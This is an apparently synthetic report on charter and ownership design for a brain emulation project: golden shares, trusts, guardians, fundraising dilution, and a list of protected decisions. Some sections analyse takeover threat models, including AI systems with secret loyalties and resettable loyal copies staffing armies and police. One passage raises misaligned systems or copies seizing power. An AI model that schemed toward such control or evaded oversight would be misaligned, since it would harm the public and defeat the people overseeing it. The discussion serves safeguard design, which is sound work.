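# Trusts, nonprofit control and golden shares as ownership forms for a brain emulation project

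## What brain emulation is, and how a company is owned and controlled

Brain emulation means reproducing a particular brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for a human being. A project that succeeded would hold templates, which are the stored emulations of individual people, and could start running copies from each one. Whoever controlled the project would control those copies, so its charter would be very important. The charter is the set of binding documents that set out who owns the project, who votes, who appoints the board and how these rules can be changed. Drafting one requires some knowledge of both neuroscience and company law.

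### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was not there.

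Technicians first preserve a dead brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place. They then cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. The slicing destroys the brain. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into fragments or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses where they meet.

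That correction has been the slowest part. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which at 166,700 neurons is the largest whole-brain connectome so far. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it would take more than 20 million working years at the same pace, and nobody plans to do it that way. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes a tracing tool from Google Research, PATHFINDER, that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, and a method that gives each neuron its own colour code of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart.

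A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds. Modellers therefore write an equation for every neuron and adjust the numbers in it until the output resembles recordings from living animals. Such recordings are scarce. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings capture roughly half the neurons for a few minutes. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely hard in mammals for the foreseeable future, and they want methods that infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules.

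The last stage is to run the model. Computers step through the equations, feed in signals from a real or virtual world and turn the output into movement.

At the end of 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps for worms and fruit flies, and partial ones for anything larger. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed, but had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. Schons would require a true emulation to include a wiring diagram, the relevant non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and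 connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these, even for a worm.

Some projects with similar names are not attempting brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Functional MRI, one of the plan's two imaging methods, cannot distinguish individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation on the definition above.

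### The fly demonstration of March 2026

The difference between the two words became a public dispute in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding beside an image of flickering neurons. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent behavioural accuracy in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, but did not explain how accuracy was measured. Andregg also said that the team could not trace the fly's motor neurons, because nobody had scanned its body, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

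Two days later Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, carry out the movement. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

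That loop largely leaves out learning, hunger, arousal and hormones. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand and read only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. Activity in the visual system is prominent in the video but had little effect on what the fly did.

Critics focused on the controllers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into coordinated steps, and that Eon modelled none of them. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model without changing the video much. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even a random signal could pass for fly behaviour once the body model had smoothed it. The foundation would test an emulation by checking whether its neurons fire in the same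 patterns as a living fly's, and would count it as an upload only if it carried an individual's memories.

In *The digital sphinx*, a University of Washington group wired a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained the connecting layers until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the walking cannot show that the brain model was right. The journal's reviewers accepted this warning but wanted stronger controls, such as repeating the test with the worm's wiring shuffled. One reviewer noted that worm circuits generate rhythms, which might have helped the fly walk.

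Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard earlier fly models that nobody called uploads would also qualify. The critics have the stronger argument about the word "upload", but their argument doesn't discredit the underlying brain model, whose predictions about feeding and grooming had matched recordings from real flies reasonably well before Eon used it. If a charter's duties begin when "an emulation" exists, the charter needs a test that outsiders can apply, because a company's own announcement is poor evidence of whether one exists.

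### How far off a human emulation is

Estimates of when brain emulation will arrive differ by most of a century. Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. Schons also thinks a human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but puts the error on that date at 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, put human emulation "a few decades away" in May 2026, but it was presenting the report that Schons led, so its estimate is hardly independent.

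Neuroscientists in general are more cautious. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. The median predicted dates for emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans, and the median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part, and the survey closed in October 2024, before PATHFINDER appeared, so its dates may be too late. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up every step, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be fixed, cut and imaged.

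If a charter were signed now, the first human template could still be anywhere from twenty years to a century away. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from data on many brains and without any one person's memories. A charter that covered only the templates of named individuals would not apply to them.

Current brain emulation groups have taken several legal forms. Eon Systems PBC is a public benefit corporation whose long-term aim is to emulate a mouse brain and then a human one (Nemitz, 2026, *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*). The Carboncopies Foundation is a nonprofit funded partly by donations, and it also offers to vet start-ups for investors. E11 Bio, which developed the protein colour codes, is also a nonprofit, and the Allen Institute is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Stanford's project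 is part of the university and is funded by private gifts of undisclosed size. It is hard to tell from these legal forms who could take control of a group, because that depends on votes.

### Shares, boards and amendments

A share in a company carries voting rights, which are a say in certain decisions, and economic rights, which are a claim on profits and on whatever remains if the company closes. Shareholders do not run the business. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional pattern, in which shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work.

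Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the company's business and affairs, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. That exception gives drafters much of their freedom to arrange control differently. The certificate is the founding document that a company files with the state. In this report, "charter" includes the certificate, bylaws, trust deeds and shareholder agreements.

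Shareholders elect directors for one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), unless the company has a classified or "staggered" board, where only some seats are up for election each year. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the court struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because it conflicted with the statute on removal. Shareholders can generally remove a director without giving a reason, but a staggered board is among the exceptions.

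To change the certificate, the board usually has to propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it. The certificate can require a larger majority. If an amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, holders of that class also vote on it separately.

Suppose a company has ten identical shares and pays out $90,000 in profit. The founder owns one share and investors own nine. Each share receives $9,000 and carries one vote, so if the investors agree, they choose the whole board and can approve any amendment the board proposes.

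Now suppose the certificate gives the tenth share no claim on profits but lets its holder elect three of the five directors. The investors who hold the other nine shares elect two directors and receive all the profit, $10,000 per share. They cannot dismiss the other three directors without cause, because Delaware law gives that power to the class that elected them. A founder who also wanted money could instead keep the ordinary dividend and give the share ten votes. The founder would then receive a tenth of the profit and hold ten of the nineteen votes, enough to elect the full board.

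### Who might hold the tenth share

A purpose trust holds property, in this case shares, for a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. Since no beneficiary can complain if that purpose is neglected, the trust needs an enforcer, a person or office entitled to take the trustees to court.

A nonprofit parent is a charity or other nonprofit that controls a for-profit company, usually by holding the shares that elect the company's board. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors.

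A golden share, usually held by a government, lets its holder veto a specified list of decisions, whatever the share is worth. If the tenth share were golden, its holder might elect no directors and receive no money but could still block a sale of the company. The sale would then be a protected decision, which the company cannot take without a named party's consent.

The term "public benefit corporation" describes the duties of a company's directors, not a type of shareholder. The directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they still elect the board, so adopting the form doesn't change who holds the votes.

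Guardians are trustees or directors, not chosen by investors, who can override investors to protect the mission. They may sit on the board of a trust, a nonprofit parent or the company itself. They are meant to prevent capture, which is lasting control of the protected decisions by a group that the charter's drafters wanted to restrain. Many charters contain a removal clause, which lets others, usually a large majority of shareholders, dismiss the guardians or end their powers. If the owners of eight of the nine investor shares could cancel the tenth share's special rights, the guardians would keep control only while the owners of at least two of the nine refused to do so.

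## List the decisions to protect and the people who might seize them

A special share protects only the decisions that the charter attaches to it. A veto over mergers, for example, would not stop a chief executive from giving a friend a copy of a template. The drafter must therefore identify what the project would own and which uses of it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

Nobody appears to have published an ownership plan for a brain emulation project. Researchers have predicted what emulations would do to economies and governments, and some have recommended policies such as open research, but they have written little about shares, boards or vetoes. Any lessons for emulation from OpenAI or Ben and Jerry's therefore rest on analogy, as does the list of protected decisions below.

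### What the project would own

Like other laboratory equipment, the scanners, slicing machines and microscopes can be sold or pledged to a lender. Copyright, patents and secrecy protect different parts of the software. Other people will own some tools, and the project will hold only a licence that the owner may be able to end.

Computers could be the largest expense. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* roughly estimates that one emulation, running at up to five times natural speed, would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running it all year would cost about $175 million to $700 million. At that price, a project might well rent its computers, and another company would then have physical control of them.

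A template is a file, so anyone with a copy, the software and enough computers can run it. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the project may not notice the theft. The project's right to hold the file would rest partly on the consent of the person it came from. Much of the project's knowledge would also be in the heads of its staff, where nobody can own it.

### Ten decisions to protect

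A charter could require the guardians' consent for each of these:

1. Choosing whose brain to emulate, and on what terms that person agrees. Executives, directors and large investors should be ineligible, since copies of an executive could end up staffing the company.
2. Deciding whether a program counts as an emulation. Outside testers should advise on this.
3. Running more than a set number of copies, or running them above a set speed.
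4. Altering, resetting or deleting an emulation, or testing its loyalty.
5. Giving anyone exclusive access to an emulation, whether that person is inside or outside the company.
6. Selling, licensing or pledging templates, software or scanners, in one deal or in a series of small ones.
7. Choosing who hosts the computers and who holds the passwords and encryption keys.
8. Publishing the emulation software, or withdrawing it from publication.
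9. Giving copies jobs in security, audit or senior management, or supplying them to an army or police force.
10. Merging, issuing new voting shares, closing the company or amending the charter, including this list.

Managers would still handle everything else, such as hiring human staff, buying microscopes and setting research priorities. If the list of protected decisions were much longer, the guardians would be running the company.

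The third item needs careful wording. If the company made hundreds of copies a day, each for an hour's work, guardians could not consider each one. A limit on the computing power available for emulations would be easier to check, because outsiders can count chips and read electricity meters.

### Why capture would matter more than in an ordinary company

When a new owner abandons a food company's mission, customers can buy other food and employees can look for other jobs. But whoever captured an emulation project could produce workers, and possibly officials and soldiers.

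Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies standard economics to a world where emulations, or "ems", are cheap. An employer trains one em and copies it a million times. By the time employers can choose among ems made from about a thousand people, wages have fallen to within roughly four times the hardware cost, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Strong central rulers become more feasible, because a leader can run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with short-lived copies. The choice of early templates is important because the first people scanned, like the first cities to host ems, gain an advantage.

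Hanson's picture depends on competitive markets with little regulation. A single project holding the only human templates would face no such competition, so its owners could keep much more of the gain. Hanson's book also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which now looks wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds almost no overlap between forecasts for human emulation and forecasts for AI that matches people generally. If AI is already doing most work when the first template runs, extra workers will be worth much less. A template would still contain one person's memories, secrets and relationships, which alone could make an emulation of a general or a central banker valuable.

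The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), rejects the idea that ems would dominate humans and compares them to employees, who do not dominate shareholders. This is only partly reassuring for people drafting a charter, because if ems stay under their owners' control, a great deal depends on who the owners are.

#### Loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an organisation could produce reliably loyal emulations. It saves an emulation's state, then runs copies through psychological tests and staged situations and inspects the running software until it knows what the emulation is loyal to. It then makes as many copies as it needs. After a short period of work, it deletes each copy and starts a fresh one from the same saved state, so no copy has time to change its loyalties. Shulman thinks billions of such copies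 could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with enough to assign one to watch every resident.

The same method could enforce a liberal constitution. It could also help rival countries trust a treaty if each contributed copies to joint inspection teams, and those copies were regularly reset to their saved states so they could not carry secrets home. The outcome depends on who controls the saved states and what they use them for.

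A project would need only one suitable volunteer who agreed to repeated deletion, and someone might. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The survey is weak evidence about views on deleting one copy while others continue, because it did not ask about that case.

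Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, raises several doubts. Evolution and human organisations have often produced strong loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. If the company keeps resetting every copy to one saved state, it loses what the copies learned in different jobs, and there may be no way to combine those lessons in one mind. Property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more cheaply, especially since an em could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed.

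These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would run the world, the claim Hanson mainly argues against. They are less reassuring about an executive who wanted to keep control of a single company, because that executive would need loyalty only within the company, and Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained em would find it somewhat easier to share values.

#### Fewer people to persuade

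Someone who seizes a government normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them, or developers could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself. The report is about AI in general, but tested copies of one brain emulation could serve the same purpose.

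One objection is that nobody keeps a technical lead for long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that other laboratories, and eventually open models, will catch up. Its author is not reassured, because a smaller group could then cause serious disruption. Emulation might also spread more slowly than AI software, since a rival would need scanners, preserved brains and a great deal of tissue work, although stealing a template would remove most of that delay.

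A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* objects that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check, so misaligned systems might take power for themselves. Copies of a trusted lieutenant would pose a similar risk, because they might decide that they should be in charge. If they all came from one saved state, they might all decide this at once. An executive's plan to seize the company could therefore fail, and the copies who work there could take control instead.

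#### Stolen computing power

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors from theft, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal processing time. Publishing the technology makes it safer when computers are secure and may make it more dangerous when they are not. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect good security, so they favour open research and free software.

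Eckersley and Sandberg wrote before AI systems became capable hackers, which weakens the case for committing to openness in advance. A charter signed now could require the guardians to decide on publication nearer the time, with advice from security specialists independent of the project. They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The high running costs estimated above would also make the effects more gradual, for as long as those costs last.

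### How investors, executives and states could gain control

Investors can use a shortage of money to gain control. Suppose an early investor buys shares and gets a board seat and a veto over later fundraising. When the project next runs short, the investor can block any rescue funding unless it comes with new terms, such as more votes per share or an end to the guardians' special rights. The directors may agree because the project would otherwise close. The board and a majority of shareholders can then make the change under the ordinary amendment rules, without breaking the charter.

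Executives start with better information and daily control. A chief executive might choose the first template, give the encryption keys to two or three allies, decide what the board hears about progress, and replace human engineers with copies as they leave. By the time the directors become suspicious, they may still have the legal power to dismiss the executive but have no one else who can operate the system. The first, seventh and ninth items on the list should stop this early, provided the guardians can inspect the computers without the executive's permission.

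A state could start to gain control as a customer. Its defence ministry might pay for computers, then ask for them to be kept at a secure site, then limit access to staff with security clearance. Directors without clearance could then no longer see what the project is doing. A state may have a strong motive to do this. Shulman argues that if emulations made an economy double in weeks, one country could quickly gain overwhelming economic and military power, and its rivals would feel pressure to drop their own restrictions. A state can also issue an order, which no private charter can overrule.

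### Gaining control without buying shares

A buyer who wants the templates could buy the files, software and scanners without buying the company. The company's charter would remain intact but would no longer govern those assets. Delaware law gives shareholders a vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, but the shareholders may favour the sale, and a series of smaller sales may never trigger the vote. A lender may also claim the templates if the project pledges them as security and then misses a payment.

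A licence can transfer as much control as a sale. Suppose a project has one human template and owes two years' rent to the company that hosts its computers. The host offers to cancel the debt in return for an exclusive, permanent licence to run the template, make copies and pass the licence on. The project would still own the template and keep its board, but the host would control how the template is used. A charter that restricted only sales would not prevent this, so the fifth and sixth items also cover licences and exclusive access.

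Rivals can also hire the staff. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a project would produce partial emulations, and tools for making them, long before it completed a human emulation, and that AI developers could use both to build more capable systems. Departing employees would take methods with them, and outsiders would learn something just from hearing that a method worked. The author thinks it somewhat implausible that a large project could prevent leaks until it finished. A company called Flourish, which the essay says has $500 million in funding, already employs neuroscientists who hope to find the brain's "core algorithm".

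The author claims no expertise in neuroscience and accepts that AI research seems to have borrowed little from brain research so far. AI has also advanced a long way without detailed brain models, so partial emulations may be worth less to AI developers than the essay assumes. Even so, if a charter's protections begin only when a full human emulation exists, a rival could already have taken most of what matters. Confidentiality agreements help, but a charter cannot forbid people to change jobs, and those who leave take their knowledge with them. It can, however, divide sensitive work among several teams and give guardians access to the security logs.

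Whoever runs the computers may be able to take control of the project without a licence or the staff. A hosting company could shut the project down, or its administrators could copy files as they passed through. Using two hosts and encrypting stored files would reduce these risks, but the machine has to decrypt a template to run it, and a dishonest host may be able to read it then. If the project owned its computers, it wouldn't need a host, but it would have to raise much more money.

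### When the staff are copies

Human employees are a check on whoever runs a company, because they can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign together. They can also use that power to save an executive's job, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when most of them threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

A copied employee who runs on the company's machines may have no way to leave. The copy would need a computer elsewhere, money to pay for it, and someone willing to transfer the file. The company could pause the copy before it arranged these, or restore a version saved before a dispute began, which would not remember the grievance.

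Copies might hesitate to report even a crime. Hanson expects ems to sometimes live through simulated situations that they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal. An executive could therefore discourage whistleblowing just by telling ems that some requests to do wrong were tests.

Caplan, in a dispute with Hanson about slavery, makes the most pessimistic prediction. He expects the people who create ems to choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and to select for docility. They will run a few dozen copies under extreme incentives to find out how well each can perform, then threaten the rest with pain if they do worse. Organised rebellion would be unlikely because docile workers would not attempt it. Hanson answers that slavery would bring little profit when wages are already close to the cost of hardware.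 That may be true for an ordinary employer, but someone who wants control of a company or a country might pay extra for obedience.

Copies would have some bargaining power. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and expects clans to negotiate over work as a unit and even to buy stakes in the firms that employ them. If a thousand workers are copies of the same person, an instruction that offends one may offend them all, and the company could lose its whole workforce at once. A clan of that size could also threaten to strike unless it got board seats, so the charter would have to protect the company from its staff as well as from its chief executive.

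Several rules would help with both problems. The charter could limit the share of posts held by copies of any one person, and keep some humans in security, finance and the control room. It could let copied staff contact the guardians through a channel the executives cannot read, and require the company to keep a record of every reset. Guardians could also pay for space on an independent computer where a copy could keep running after it resigned. This would be expensive at the prices estimated above, but without it a copy that resigned could be deleted. An emulated guardian would need the same protections, since the machine's owner could reset a guardian as easily as an employee.

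### If emulations are persons

A charter can assign ownership of microscopes, computers and software, but not of a person. If a court or parliament decided that emulations were persons, a contract to sell one would probably be void, and running one without its agreement might be a crime. Caplan expects the law not to recognize emulations as persons, because most people will not regard them as human, and also doubts that they would be conscious. Nobody can settle whether they would be conscious now, and the accepted answer may change while the charter is in force.

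The safest approach is to write rules that work whether emulations turn out to be property or persons. The charter can give a custodian duties towards each template and each running copy, and restrict their "transfer" rather than their "sale". The custodian would then hold emulations subject to strict limits if they are property, and its duties of care could continue without any claim to ownership if they are persons. Chomanski, a philosopher who examines how emulated minds would be vulnerable and what might protect them, treats human-like and animal-like emulations separately. A charter would need to do the same if its project, like Eon Systems, planned to start with a mouse. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with living ones, which would give the guardians a starting point before any human template existed.

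Because scanning destroys the brain, the donor must consent beforehand, and only the emulation can object afterwards. Hanson suggests that emulations who can veto new copies of themselves would feel a stronger sense of owning their lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* predicts that most copies will begin when an emulation accepts a job, but mentions unregulated futures in which emulations have no veto. The charter should guarantee them a veto. Even then, a company that selects agreeable people will rarely be refused, so an adviser whom the company does not pay should speak to the emulation before it decides. If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, no single donor will have consented for them, and the guardians will have to decide whether to run them at all.

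Emulations that count as persons may also have votes. If every copy had one, whoever owned the computers could make enough copies to win a majority in a country, or in a company that gave its staff a vote. *3. Uploading*, an online essay, proposes that all copies of one person should share a single vote and a single set of rights, traced back to the original human. Sharing a vote would remove the incentive to make copies for an election. Sharing every right makes less sense, because a right not to suffer cannot be divided among copies. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by running speed could work, but it would require intrusive monitoring, and faster copies would have more votes for as long as someone could pay for their speed.

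Personhood would matter most if the project failed. Creditors would not be bound by the charter and could take the computers running the emulations. The project could fund a reserve in advance, held by a separate trust. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to fall roughly in proportion to its speed. If he is right, and the hourly estimate above is for the full five times natural speed, an emulation would cost about $35 million to $140 million a year at natural speed and $35,000 to $140,000 a year at a thousandth of that speed. A modest reserve could then keep a few emulations running very slowly while a court decided who should look after them.

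## Work out how much outside money the project needs

A drafter should settle the budget before choosing an owner, because some forms of ownership work only without outside investors. If donations or sales cover the costs, a trust or foundation can own the company without answering to such investors, as at the clothing firm Patagonia and the engineering group Bosch. Investors who put in billions of dollars will expect a share of the profits and usually some voting rights. A drafter who chooses the owner first may find that nobody will fund the project on those terms, and then have to renegotiate the charter as the money runs out.

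### What an emulation would cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, would cost low hundreds of millions of dollars. It puts a mouse emulation at $1 billion or more and a human one at $10 billion or more, in line with the tens of billions that Schons expects.

These estimates assume that each stage works before the next begins and that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. For mice and humans, they also assume that researchers can infer much of a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative. Schons says the costs could "easily" be wrong by a factor of ten. If they are too low by that much, a mouse emulation might cost $10 billion and a human emulation hundreds of billions.

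The human estimate also depends on mapping becoming much cheaper. Schons calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion if the cost grew with the size of the brain. That is a little over $1 per neuron. Recent fruit fly maps cost about $100 per neuron, and in rodents the proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about one cent per neuron.

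Estimates can also fall quickly. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it could be done for about $100 million, but that figure is untested because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

A project must also pay to run the emulations it builds. Schons estimates that a human emulation made of the simplest model neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors. That number falls within the range used for the earlier estimate of $175 million to $700 million a year. At the same prices, a hundred copies would cost $17.5 billion to $70 billion a year. Income is even harder to predict, and the summary lists a study of potential market sizes among the work that still needs funding.

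A sensible budget would therefore have three stages, for insect, mouse and human brains. Donors could plausibly pay for the insect stage, and perhaps for the mouse stage. Only the human stage clearly needs more money than philanthropy has usually provided, and it may be decades away. A project that sells voting shares now to prepare for the human stage would give up control long before it needs the money.

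### How ordinary fundraising loses control

Suppose the founders own a million shares with one vote each. To sell 20 percent of the company, they issue 250,000 new shares, which make up a fifth of the new total. The founders still have a million shares, but only 80 percent of the votes. Each further round that sells 20 percent leaves them with four-fifths of their previous percentage. Employees usually receive shares too, so in the last column they get 10 percent before the first round.

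| Rounds completed | Founders' votes | Founders' votes with employee shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 46.1% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 36.9% |

The founders lose their majority in the fourth round, or in the third if employees hold shares. With 41 percent, they can still win a vote when investors disagree, but investors who act together can outvote them.

These figures may be optimistic for an emulation project. To raise $1 billion by selling 20 percent of the company, the project must persuade investors that the company is worth $5 billion, including their money. To raise $20 billion for the same share, the company would have to be worth $100 billion. A company with no product may have to sell much more than a fifth at a time.

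Investors can also gain control before they have most of the votes. The lead investor in each major round usually gets a board seat, and investors often get vetoes over important decisions (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*).

Founders whom many investors want to back can resist some of this. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI fundraising, describes deals in which investors can veto a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. This term helps founders but does little to protect a mission, because they can still sell at a high price. The guardians would need to be able to refuse a high bid for the templates.

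### Ways to raise money without selling votes

#### Grants

A project can take a grant without giving up shares, but donors rarely give enough for a very large project and often restrict how it spends the money. OpenAI began in 2015 with $1 billion in pledged donations. By 2019 it had decided it needed billions more for computers and staff, and it opened a for-profit arm to investors. An emulation project could also need investors' money after it emulates a mouse brain.

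A donor who pays year by year can also threaten to stop. If there is only one donor, that threat may give them as much power as a majority of the votes. The project can reduce this leverage by asking for the full cost of each stage upfront, which is realistic for an insect brain but much less so for a human one.

#### Non-voting shares

Suppose the founders keep 100 voting shares and sell 150 non-voting shares. They receive 40 percent of the profits and hold every vote. Investors will probably pay less for non-voting shares, or ask for contractual rights instead. Investors can still refuse to fund the next round, and may keep a class vote on some charter changes.

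The drafter should also check whether the non-voting shares can gain votes later. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the AI company's stock market listing, describes non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", which generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If all 150 shares in the example gained votes this way, the founders would fall to 40 percent of the votes. Anthropic's founders avoid this because a special share gives them a fixed 50.1 percent of the general vote. An emulation project could instead bar its non-voting shares from ever gaining votes, though investors would find them harder to sell.

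#### Capped returns

When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit parent. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps.

A cap on returns of 100 times the investment might be too low for brain emulation, though critics thought it was too high to matter. An investor who sees a 5 percent chance of success needs a return of 20 times to break even on average. If the money is tied up for 20 years and could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, the investor needs about 135 times. A drafter who wants a cap can expect to raise little money under it until the odds improve.

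A cap also lasts only while the company doesn't need money from investors who object to it. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024 on condition that it remove the cap within two years. After a restructuring in October 2025, all shareholders held ordinary stock that rises in value with the company, apparently without a cap.

Weiss adds that many investors in AI companies want something other than profit on their shares. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. A cloud company with capped shares could still earn uncapped profits from renting out computers, and an investor in an emulation project could profit from using a template. Weiss also suggests that capped investors will resist spending on safety now to make the company more valuable later, since they gain little from the extra value. That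 is plausible for investors close to the cap, but an investor far below it has much the same incentives as any other shareholder.

#### Debt

Lenders get no votes while the borrower pays on time, but a project with no income has nothing to pay with. If it borrowed $1 billion at 9 percent and added the interest to the loan every quarter, it would owe about $5.9 billion after 20 years. If it could not pay, it would lose whatever it had pledged, so pledging templates is a protected decision. Some loans convert into shares, and lenders to start-ups often ask for the right to buy shares. A drafter should count these shares as possible votes from the day the project signs the loan.

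Debt suits equipment that another company would want to buy if the project failed, such as microscopes and standard computers, but it is a poor way to fund decades of research.

#### Prepaid licences

A drug company might pay in advance to run experiments on a mouse emulation. The project would raise money without selling shares and would learn what customers wanted. But it would owe the company work or access, perhaps at a price that later looked far too low, and the company could demand its money back if the project fell behind.

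Some companies have already used licences instead of takeovers. Weiss describes deals in 2024 in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft each hired staff from a struggling AI start-up and licensed its technology. The start-ups used the fees to repay their investors.

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft offer a better example, because they excluded artificial general intelligence from the technology that Microsoft could license. An emulation project could likewise exclude human templates and the means of making them, and sell licences only for wiring data, tracing software and animal models. It would have to define the excluded items carefully, because an important customer will press for a narrow definition as human emulation gets closer.

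### Money that arrives in stages

Investors rarely pay the full cost of a risky project at once. They fund one stage, look at the results and decide whether to fund the next. This is reasonable when the science may fail, but the company must keep asking for money. Existing investors have a further advantage over the company because, if they refuse to continue, other investors will wonder what they know.

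Weiss gives an example of how this can defeat honest guardians who hold every formal power. A company has a product that is worth 5 units to society if released now, or 15 if the company first takes time to add a safety feature. Its only investor threatens to withdraw unless the company releases the product now. Without the investor, the company would close and society would get nothing, so the guardians give in and society gets 5 units instead of 15.

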